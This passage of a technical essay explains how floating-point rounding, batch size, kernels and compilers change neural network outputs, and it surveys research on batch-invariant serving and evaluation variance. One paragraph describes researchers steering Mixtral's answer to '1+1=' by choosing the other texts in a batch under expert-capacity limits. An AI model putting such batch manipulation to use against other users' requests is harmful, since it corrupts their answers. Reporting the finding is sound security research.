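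The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. It had no clock or external components, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts, and the search took thousands of generations. In a conventional digital design, a clock gives signals time to settle at a clear 0 or 1 before the next step. Without a clock, small differences in timing and voltage can affect the result, and these vary between chips.

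The final circuit occupied an array of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells had no path connecting them to the working part of the circuit, yet fixing their outputs at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. These cells must have influenced the working part through physical properties that a diagram of the logic and wiring leaves out, so such a diagram could not fully explain what the circuit did.

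Thompson's search and Foerster's both scored the running system, so they could reward any effect that helped, including effects the designers had not described. Underflow follows a fixed rule, so another machine with the same settings will reproduce it, whereas Thompson's circuit relied on physical properties of a particular chip that another chip of the same model might not share.

### What floating-point networks can represent

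Mathematicians have recently studied how much rounding could contribute in principle. In exact real arithmetic, a network with a suitable non-linear activation function and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. This is the classical universal approximation theorem. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a stronger result for floating-point networks. For any function f, continuous or not, some network outputs exactly f(x), rounded to the format, for every floating-point input x between −1 and 1. The result holds for ReLU and most other common activation functions, and even for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and would make the network linear in exact arithmetic.

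Exact agreement is possible because a floating-point format contains only finitely many numbers. The proof first uses rounding to build a threshold function, which maps every input up to some value z to one number and every larger input to another. It then combines thresholds into detectors that respond only to inputs in a particular box, and then into detectors for arbitrary sets of inputs. Finally, it adds the detectors' outputs, with weights chosen so that rounding brings each total to exactly the right value.

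Using floating-point arithmetic, programs that consist of a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, with constants but no loops or branches, can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite inputs, eventually stops, and returns numbers or infinities. In real arithmetic, they could compute only polynomials.

These are existence proofs, and the networks they construct can be enormous. FP32 has about 2.1 billion values between −1 and 1, and an MNIST image contains 784 pixel values. The theorem doesn't imply that a network of practical size can do the same, or that any training method would find it.

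Hwang and colleagues also assumed that the machine adds numbers from left to right and rounds every activation function correctly. GPUs often do neither. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier work to any order of addition and to activation functions with small errors in their last digits. A network can represent every function only if its first layer can distinguish any two different inputs. They proved that a suitable version of this condition is also sufficient, and that implementations of ReLU, GELU, tanh, sine and several others satisfy it. Correctly rounded cosine does not satisfy it in various formats. The theorem establishes when a suitable network exists for a given order of addition. It does not guarantee that a network already in use will compute the same function when the order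 changes.

### Why a proof about the equations may fail for the program

A theorem about a real-number network applies to the running program only if each step of its proof survives rounding and the limited range of the format. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a small subnetwork from an earlier proof, which is meant to return the smaller of two numbers:

½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

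The first two terms together equal x + y, and the last two subtract the distance between x and y, so in exact arithmetic the result is the smaller number. In BF16, if x = 256 and y = 0.25, the exact sum of 256.25 and the exact difference of 255.75 both round to 256, so the subnetwork returns ½(256 − 256) = 0 instead of 0.25. A proof that uses this subnetwork therefore needs further work before it establishes anything about the BF16 program. Another earlier proof multiplies by a constant that may be too large for the format to represent.

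Rounding can also let a network do something that is provably impossible with exact real numbers. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normally receive explicit information about each token's position. Without it, a standard real-number transformer with no restriction on which tokens can attend to each other is "permutation equivariant", meaning that shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, prove that this need not hold in floating point, because attention adds up contributions from the tokens and the rounded total can depend on their order. If all the tokens are different and the machine adds from left to right, an attention layer can recover the order of every token from the third onwards. It cannot distinguish the order of the first two, because a +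 b and b + a always round to the same value.

The same paper finds that floating-point transformers can represent all permutation-equivariant functions when inputs are short enough, but cannot represent some of them when inputs are sufficiently long. This is because repeatedly adding the same number to a floating-point total eventually stops changing it, just as adding 1 to 256 has no effect in BF16. Real-number transformers do not have this limitation.

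This matters for robustness certificates, which are proofs that no small change to an input, such as slightly altering an image's pixels, can change a network's classification. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, rounding in the deployed program could break the guarantee near a decision boundary. Some verification methods allow for floating-point errors. Hwang and colleagues show that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions and whose robustness can be proved by tracking the range of every intermediate value. As with their other results, the proof doesn't provide a practical way to train the network.

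### Whether ordinary training exploits rounding

None of this work shows that a large model has learned to compute with rounding through ordinary gradient training. Foerster had to reduce the activations to about 10^-38 and replace backpropagation with a search that scored networks by running them. Murphy designed his activation function around FP16 and supplied its derivative by hand. The theorems are about possible networks rather than trained ones.

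The effect is probably rare, because large models already get non-linearity from their activation functions and so gain little from an accidental source of it. The formulas used to compute their gradients also generally ignore rounding. The effect is still possible because training measures error on outputs that include rounding, so rounding has some influence on the final weights. Rounding's tendency to disturb training is better documented.

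Researchers could look for such reliance by running a trained model at higher precision, for instance in FP32 instead of BF16, and checking whether it loses an ability. Foerster's network should fail a similar test in which denormals are switched on. A change in the generated text, as in the TinyLlama runs, would not be enough to show reliance.

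## Why the same prompt can give different outputs: batch size, kernels and compilers

Ordinary language models probably don't use rounding errors to compute, but rounding can still change their output. A commercial model may give two different replies to the same prompt, even with the temperature at zero. If the service keeps the same weights, number format and processors, a change of format like the one in the TinyLlama experiment cannot explain this, so something else must differ between the requests.

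### The common explanation

The usual explanation combines rounding with the parallel design of GPUs. If each core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. The hardware operation that allows this, called an atomic add, guarantees that every contribution is included but does not fix the order. Floating-point addition is not associative, because each result is rounded, so the same program with the same inputs could produce a slightly different total each time.

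Thinking Machines agrees that atomic adds have this effect but argues that they are not the cause here, because a language model's forward pass, the calculation from tokens to logits, normally contains none. Kernel authors rarely need them. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums by itself, and with a small one, the kernel can split each sum and combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also state in *LLM-42* that the kernels in the forward pass do not use atomic additions. Some training operations do use them, including a widely used method for calculating the gradients of attention.

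A short test supports the objection. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched the first bit for bit. The GPU was using many cores and rounding its results, so parallelism and rounding are not enough to produce variation. One matrix multiplication does not prove that every kernel behaves this way, but TinyLlama's exact repetition of whole answers also supports the objection.

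### How server load changes the rounding

Thinking Machines traces the variation to other users' requests to the server. The number of requests that arrive at about the same time determines the batch size, which affects how a kernel groups its additions and therefore how it rounds.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the middle steps with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on two cores. If the batch contains only one row, the kernel splits it between the cores so that neither is idle, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each core takes complete rows, and the kernel calculates ((a + b) + c) + d for each. If a row is 256, 1, 1, 1 and the machine rounds to BF16 after every addition, as in the earlier example, the total is 258 when the row is alone and 256 when it is batched with three others.

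The number of rows affects this sum, but the other users' text does not. A user can neither see nor control that number. The same thing can happen on ordinary processors and on Google's TPUs, because the load on those servers varies too.

### Run-to-run determinism and batch invariance

A kernel is run-to-run deterministic if the same complete input, including every row of the batch, always gives the same bits. It is batch-invariant if the result for one row stays the same whatever else is in the batch. Let F_n be the kernel's operation on a batch of n rows. Zhao and colleagues define batch invariance as the condition that

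if x_i = x′_j, then F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j,

for any batches X and X′ of any sizes n and m, and any positions i and j.

Standard matrix multiplication kernels usually give the same result when rerun on the same input, but their result for one row can depend on which other rows are processed with it. In another test, Thinking Machines multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by a second matrix, once by itself and once together with the other rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25, and the company reports that rerunning the script reproduces the same result. The example exaggerates the size of the effect because the matrix entries run from −1,000 to 1,000, so partial sums can reach about a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart.

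The distinction explains why a server's operator and its users can disagree about whether it is deterministic. An operator who replays exactly the same batches will get the same outputs and can fairly call the server deterministic, but a user who repeats one request may get a different output because that request is only part of the input. In terms of behavioural independence, each batch size is a different implementation of the same network, and the server may switch between implementations in the middle of a reply.

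### Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention

Normalization, or RMSNorm, is the simplest of the operations that involve long sums. The kernel adds up the squares of a vector's entries, and it normally assigns each vector to one core. A larger batch gives each core more vectors to process but doesn't change how any sum is computed. When there are fewer vectors than cores, a programmer who wants speed will split each sum across cores, which can change the result. The easiest fix is to never split the sums and accept some idle cores, since small batches finish quickly anyway.

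In matrix multiplication, small batches can lead a kernel to split its sums for the same reason. Batch size can also affect which hardware instructions the kernel uses. Modern GPUs have tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once, and instructions for different block sizes may add numbers in different internal orders. An instruction for a block of length 256 would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so a library will use a smaller one. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. Thinking Machines compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which made matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS.

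Attention is harder to make consistent because its sums run over the earlier tokens as well as over the entries of each vector, so the result can depend on how the server divides up a request's own text. Servers often process a long prompt in chunks, or reuse the key-value cache from an earlier request that began with the same words. Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32 and treats cached tokens separately from new ones. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, five in total. If the server processes the same 128 tokens together, they fill four blocks, and the additions are grouped differently. To prevent this, the server can write the new entries into the cache before attention begins, so that the layout is always the same.

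A further problem arises when the model generates one token at a time, because the kernel may then have to divide the earlier tokens into parts to keep all the cores busy. It might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 under one load and into a different number of parts under another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

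### How much the outputs vary

To measure how often these differences change the generated text, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The other differences came later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical throughout, which is strong evidence that the variation came from kernels whose results depend on the batch.

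The experiment covers a single prompt and counts any difference in wording, so it cannot show whether the load makes answers worse. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both differences in wording and whether answers got worse. They ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with greedy decoding through SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

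| Model | Problems whose text changed with load | Problems whose final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71, 93.93 and 94.01 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69, 94.92 and 94.62 per cent |

Whether these models pass the test of behavioural independence therefore depends heavily on how difference is measured. Qwen3-30B-A3B fails on 60 per cent of the problems if the text must be identical, but both models pass if the overall score may differ by up to half a percentage point. The score changes so little because answers that go from wrong to right largely offset those that go from right to wrong. Someone who sent one of the 33 problems would still have received an answer that depended on how busy the server was.

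### The cost of removing the variation

Developers need repeatable outputs for debugging and for checking each other's results, and some reinforcement learning methods work better when the serving and training programs produce the same numbers. The first repair made serving much slower. Thinking Machines measured its speed on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with one GPU and 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The standard version of vLLM, another common serving program, took 26 seconds. The deterministic version, which the company had not tried hard to optimise, took 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel.

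SGLang and vLLM have since added deterministic modes built on batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second than its standard mode on large sets of requests. It also slowed down other users' requests, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels if any request in it needed a deterministic answer. In a batch of 11, one such request cut the rate from 931 tokens per second to 415.

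Several teams have looked for methods with less overhead, and two of them rely on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning a row's result does not depend on its place in the batch if the batch size stays the same. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If the two versions disagree, it discards everything after the last matching token and continues from the recalculated token. Only requests that need determinism go through this check, so the rate in the test with 11 requests was 911 tokens per second.

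CoRun, the system from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt by itself. While generating the replies, it pads the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 in their experiments. It produced 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. The method suits large jobs that fill most of the 256 entries with real requests. For a single request, padding the batch beyond 64 entries made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant kernels it was meant to improve on.

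Xin and colleagues instead changed the step at which the serving program selects a kernel. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant, but the program chooses among them and sets their parameters according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values through which the batch influences that choice. Generating each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time with Detent and 1.67 to 10.3 times with the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. The highest ratios are misleading because some came from runs in which requests arrived faster than the slower system could handle them. In the two cases reported at loads each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent's speed also depends on tuning, and one test took more than four times as long with settings tuned for another kind of traffic as with the right ones.

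Xin and colleagues also show that a description of the algorithm is little guide to the exact bits of the output. On one model, 18 different configurations of a kernel gave exactly the same results. With another kernel, changing the width of the blocks altered 31 of 32 output values. The researchers could not tell these cases apart by reading the source code and had to run the kernels.

A mode that a developer calls deterministic may still produce varying outputs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the complete logits for identical text while varying the batch, the size of the prompt chunks and the use of cached text. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tested in vLLM and SGLang matched in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. Some of Gemma's attention layers attend only to a window of recent tokens,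 and whether one attention kernel applied that window depended on the length of the longest text in the batch. Applying the window also changed how the kernel grouped its sums, so one user's long document could alter the logits for another user's short question.

Qin and colleagues designed Vosti, a serving program, together with a mathematical proof that it is deterministic, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They point out that a deterministic program isn't necessarily correct, since one that always returned zeros would also be deterministic. All these repairs make a server give the same output for the same prompt under one fixed setup, but they don't show how close that output is to the exact mathematical result. A different GPU or kernel can still give different text.

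### When requests compete for experts

Some models' outputs depend on other requests in a second way, which exact arithmetic would not remove. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward block with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router network sends each token to one or a few of them. If many tokens go to the same expert, the GPU that holds it becomes a bottleneck, so developers sometimes limit how many tokens each expert may process.

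Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give a common formula for the limit:

capacity = round(k × C × B × T / n),

where k is the number of experts per token, C is a factor that allows some slack, B is the number of texts in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each, and n is the number of experts. With two texts of two tokens, two experts, one expert per token and C = 1, each expert can take two tokens. Suppose all four tokens prefer the first expert. The two tokens of the first text fill it, and those of the second text must go elsewhere or skip the expert block. If the second text had been alone in a batch with the same capacity, the preferred expert would have processed both its tokens.

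*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as deterministic for a batch but not for an individual text. Models differ in which tokens they drop when an expert is full. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model that drops later tokens once earlier ones have filled an expert. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), which imposes limits on a trained model to reduce delays, also considers dropping the excess at random.

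Hayes and colleagues added a capacity limit to the open model Mixtral-8×7B and found that they could change its most likely answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1 by choosing the other texts in the batch. The effect disappeared when each expert could accept half the batch. The ordinary version of Mixtral does not have this problem, because its default code sets no limit. Qwen3-235B-A22B is also a mixture-of-experts model, but competition for experts probably played no part in that test, since batch-invariant kernels alone made its 1,000 completions identical.

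Capacity limits are hard to assign to one of Marr's levels. The rule for dropping tokens is a step in the algorithm and can be stated without mentioning rounding or GPUs. But developers adopt it because of how the hardware divides work, and it makes the output depend on the whole batch instead of one prompt. The earlier definition of behavioural independence assumes an ideal result f(x) for each input x, but a model with capacity limits has no such result until the rest of the batch is specified.

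### Precision and compiler faults in a deployed model

The variation described so far occurs when all the software works as intended, but software faults can also change a model's outputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that degraded some of Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. The first fault sent requests to the wrong group of servers. The second, a configuration error on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply. The third involved number formats and a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

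In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, and the compiler, XLA, could convert some operations to FP32 for speed. Operations that should have produced the same most probable token therefore ran at different precisions and sometimes produced different ones, which removed the token from the list of candidates. The engineers added a workaround before they understood the cause.

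In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers deployed code to deal with the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a different fault in approximate top-k, a fast operation for finding the most probable tokens. Its designers had accepted small errors among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after top-k and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some other operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

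Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality of response on every kind of chip. This is a much looser standard than identical text, but the tests were not sensitive enough to detect when responses fell short of it.

A defender of behavioural independence can reasonably exclude the top-k fault, because an operation that returns the wrong tokens is not an adequate implementation. The precision mismatch is harder to exclude. The compiler's documented default setting allowed the conversions to FP32, and each conversion made the arithmetic more precise. The fault came from combining two formats that engineers accept separately, so checking each operation alone might not have revealed it.

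## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Changing the number format, kernel or batch size alters nearly every logit slightly, but at most steps the model still chooses the same token.

### When one token overtakes another

Suppose token a has the highest logit in one run, and b is any rival. Let z(a) and z(b) be their logits in that run, and let e(a) and e(b) be the amounts by which a second run's logits differ. Token b beats a in the second run if z(b) + e(b) > z(a) + e(a), which rearranges to

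e(b) − e(a) > z(a) − z(b).

If b is the runner-up, the right-hand side is the top-two margin. Du and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the chosen token changes exactly when some other token meets this condition. Only the difference between the two tokens' errors matters, so raising every logit by 0.5 would not change the choice, but errors of 0.02 in opposite directions can reverse a margin of 0.03.

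On TinyLlama, the typical difference between a BF16 logit and its FP16 counterpart was about 0.026. If, for illustration, the errors in the top two logits, a and b, are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.026, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.026, or about 0.037. A runner-up that trails by 0.01 would then overtake the leader about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent at a margin of 0.05 and 0.3 per cent at 0.1.

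Real errors are neither independent nor normal, partly because stored logits can take only certain values. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), the BF16 scores for multiple-choice answers moved in steps of 0.125, the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. In that range, two logits that truly differ by 0.01 usually round to the same value, and the software then picks one of the tied tokens by a fixed rule. FP16 numbers in the same range are eight times closer together, so an FP16 run may still score one token higher, and that token may not be the one the rule picked.

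By the same reasoning, rounding changes intermediate probabilities more than those near 0 or 100 per cent. If a token has probability p and its logit rises by a small amount δ relative to all the others, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50 per cent rises by about 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99 per cent rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) fit this pattern, with significant numerical variation for tokens with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent and much less near 0 or 100 per cent. The variation was similar for all the models and GPUs tested.

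Rounding differences can also change the output of random sampling with a fixed seed. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so two runs differ only in their logits. A rounding difference in the logits can then change the chosen token if the highest totals are close enough.

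### From one token to a different text

An answer stays the same only if none of its tokens change. If each token had an independent probability p of changing, an answer of T tokens would stay the same with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would stay the same about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. These figures are only illustrations, since the chance of a change varies greatly from token to token.

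After the first changed token, the two runs are continuing different texts, so later differences no longer depend on rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of rounding from the effect of different preceding text by giving a second machine the original text up to each token and having it generate only the next one, with the same seed. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched. If each token matched independently at a rate of 98 per cent, only about 13 per cent of 100-token answers would match throughout, so whole answers can differ often even when the match rate per token is high.

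Longer answers do not always diverge more often, however. When Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama in BF16 and FP16, 41 per cent of its answers to GSM8K problems, which averaged about 170 tokens, were identical in both formats. Answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, averaged about 600 tokens. If answers diverged at a constant rate per token, about 4 per cent of these would have been identical, but 44 per cent were. This is probably because some prompts lead to more close choices than others. Answers with many close choices tend to diverge early, so those still identical after the first hundred tokens mostly have few close choices left. The sample of 50 MATH-500 problems is small, but the gap between 4 and 44 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

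### BF16 against FP16 on one GPU

The team repeated the comparison on six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, using 100 GSM8K problems per model. They also tried a partial repair, which recalculates the logits in FP32 whenever the top two are less than 0.001 apart.

| Model | Answers that differed | Answers that differed after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 41 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 59 | 37 |
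| OLMoE-1B-7B | 66 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100 | 100 |

The figure of 100 per cent probably reflects more than ordinary rounding, because it comes from one of the models whose middle layers sometimes produced "not a number" in FP16. Without that figure, the range is 49 to 82 per cent.

To find out why some prompts diverged and others did not, Du and colleagues compared the margin between the two leading tokens on TinyLlama. At the first differing token, 30 of the 59 diverging prompts had an exact tie in BF16. For the prompts that agreed, the median margin at a randomly chosen step was about 5.9. This contrast is partly a product of the method, since a token can change only where the margin is small. The rounding errors are more informative, because the difference between the errors of the two leading tokens averaged 0.039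 in the diverging group and 0.036 in the other. The diverging prompts therefore had smaller margins rather than larger rounding errors.

The choice was often visibly close before the calculation ended. The researchers applied the output projection to the vectors from earlier layers to see which token would rank first if the model stopped there. One layer before the last, the token eventually chosen already ranked first on 90 per cent of the prompts where the formats agreed, but on only 39 per cent of those where they diverged. Up to that point, the same token nearly always ranked first in both formats. Small differences stored in the key-value cache also contributed. In 25 of the 59 cases, the formats agreed on the disputed token when the team recalculated that step from scratch.

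### Five interventions

If flips are swaps between two nearly equal logits, it should be possible to predict which repairs work. The team tested five repairs on TinyLlama, where 41 of the 100 answers agreed at the start.

Rounding every logit to a multiple of 0.001 and settling ties by a shared rule had no effect, because the typical disturbance is 26 times that size. Multiplying all logits by a constant also had no effect, because it enlarges margins and errors equally. The FP32 repair in the table raised agreement to 63 per cent. Recalculating only the top two logits worked just as well, as expected if third-placed tokens almost never win. Running both formats in parallel and using FP32 to settle their disagreements gave complete agreement but took twice as much computation.

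Wider use of FP32 sometimes lowered agreement. When the team extended the repair to the normalization step just before the output projection, agreement fell from 63 to 44 per cent. Recalculating the logits at every step, not only the close ones, gave 60 per cent. According to the team, a partial recalculation can change tokens at steps where the two formats would otherwise have agreed, and each such change starts a new divergence.

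When two runs did all their arithmetic in FP32 but stored their weights in different formats, one in BF16 and the other in FP16, 88 per cent of their answers agreed. When the weights were in FP32 as well, all the answers agreed, so FP32 does not itself cause differences. The other 12 per cent had differed because rounding the weights on loading gave the two runs slightly different networks. Someone who defines an algorithm by its exact weights could exclude those cases from a test of behavioural independence, but not most of the other disagreements, because a single set of BF16 weights gave identical text on only 42 per cent of prompts when run once with BF16 arithmetic and once with FP32.

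Comparing FP16 and BF16 answers with FP32 answers gives a good indication of which format is closer to the exact mathematics. TinyLlama's FP16 answers matched the full FP32 answers on 90 per cent of prompts, and its BF16 answers matched on 42 per cent. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 82 and 23 per cent.

### Twelve hardware settings

Yuan and colleagues kept the format fixed and varied the machine instead. They ran each of four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. One test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The table gives the standard deviation of the AIME score across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

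| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. If a coin toss decided each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. In BF16, changing the hardware therefore affected this model's score about as much as those coin tosses would. Scores were steadier on larger and easier tests. For example, the same model's standard deviation on MATH-500 was 1.04 points.

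Answer lengths also varied. For the two reasoning models on AIME in BF16, the standard deviation of an answer's length across the settings averaged more than 9,000 tokens. Researchers trying to make reasoning shorter could therefore mistake the effect of a different GPU for a gain in efficiency.

More precise formats delayed the first difference. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, it appeared on average at token 46 in BF16 and token 430 in FP16, and it did not appear in FP32. FP16 reduced the variation in probabilities several-fold, but this didn't always make a reasoning model's score more stable, as the table shows. A later difference can still change the final answer when thousands of tokens remain. Even in FP32, 24 per cent of that model's answers to a set of hard programming problems differed somewhere, although its accuracy varied by only 0.4 points.

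Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before multiplying by it. It was almost as consistent as full FP32 and used 34 per cent less memory.

### Changed wording and changed competence

As with server load, the average score can stay about the same while results on individual problems change. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B answered 19 of 100 GSM8K problems correctly in only one of two number formats, nine in BF16 and ten in FP16. Its overall accuracy was 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16.

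The same model's results on programming tasks were very different. HumanEval consists of 164 short programming tasks, each with tests for the finished code. The BF16 and FP16 versions had identical tokens in 26.2 per cent of cases, but both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6 per cent. Many differences in a program, such as the name of a variable, do not affect what it does. In arithmetic, a single changed digit can spoil the result, and digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as in the text overall. This may explain part of the contrast between arithmetic and programming.

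The test conditions may also have contributed to the high rate on GSM8K. The team used a bare prompt without the chat template that the model was trained on, which lowers accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, tested with its chat template, solved 66 per cent of the problems, and only 2 per cent changed between right and wrong. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the model differs too. Results can also agree because a model fails almost every task. TinyLlama's programs passed or failed identically in both formats, but it solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks.

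A change in competence would mean that one implementation is reliably better than another. The nine-to-ten split doesn't suggest this. On HumanEval, all four changed verdicts favoured FP16, but if neither format were better, four changes would all favour the same format one time in eight.

Random sampling suggests that the AIME results don't reflect a change in competence, even though they look more like one. Yuan and colleagues also drew 64 random answers to each problem and averaged the scores, for six combinations of GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of that average across the six combinations was below 0.9 points for every model and number format. For the reasoning model with the 9-point swings, it was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. The hardware thus had little effect on the model's average performance, but it affected which of the model's possible answers a single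 greedy run produced.

As in the server-load tests, behavioural independence holds well for average ability if the average covers enough answers. It does not hold for wording or for every individual verdict.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Yuan and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion weights. Du and colleagues tested their repairs on models of up to 7 billion weights and checked only for divergence on models of up to 12 billion. The clearest result on a larger model comes from Xin and colleagues, who compared server loads and found that Llama-3.1-70B's wording often changed but its final answer rarely did.

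Rounding differences still change the wording of larger models' answers. It is harder to tell whether larger models are more consistent in which problems they get right, because a model that solves about 95 per cent of a test has few problems on which a rounding difference could change the result. A fairer comparison would give large models problems that they solve about half the time.

### Consequences for evaluations

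A single greedy run is a poor measurement on a small benchmark, even though it involves no deliberate randomness. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per problem and reporting the average score, average answer length and error bars. Researchers with only enough compute for one greedy run should use FP32.

Another option is to measure the variation and ignore any difference no larger than that. *Factorized Context Attention* ran Qwen3-4B on 225 multiple-choice questions, first one at a time and then in batches of eight. Five or six answers changed, depending on how the model gave them. Some changes were gains and others losses, so the total score never moved by more than three questions on any model or kernel tested, and the paper treated differences of up to three as noise. This threshold would need to be measured again for a different test.

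In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a greedy answer from Qwen3-8B changed at token 58 when the prompt ran in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128. The pattern did not recur when the test was repeated, and a single example is weak evidence of how often such changes occur.

The problem was visible in commercial-style use before researchers understood these mechanisms well. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have made the outputs deterministic, but accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. They proposed reporting agreement between raw texts separately from agreement between extracted answers, which would have distinguished the HumanEval result from the GSM8K one.

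Outside benchmarks, developers also rely on repeatable outputs for regression tests, which check that an update has broken nothing, and for language models that grade other models' answers (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). A regression test that requires identical text will raise many false alarms, but comparing only total scores could miss 19 changed verdicts in 100. Recording the verdict on each problem, along with the number format, GPU type and batch size, avoids both mistakes.

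## How arithmetic precision affects what a network learns

Running a finished model in a different number format leaves its weights unchanged, apart from any rounding when the software loads them. During training, however, each weight update depends on rounded results, and the next update starts from the weights it produced. Since the weights belong to the algorithmic level, an implementation detail that affects training can change the algorithm itself, and running the finished model in FP32 will not undo that change.

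The definition of behavioural independence also applies to training if we treat the learning procedure as the algorithm, the training data as its input and the trained model as its output. Comparing what the trained models can do is a better test than requiring identical weights, which would be too strict because two runs that start from different random weights also finish with different ones.

### Two programs for one model

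Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. A language model generates several answers to each problem, a checker gives each answer a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast serving program such as vLLM, then use a separate training program to recalculate the answers' probabilities and update the weights.

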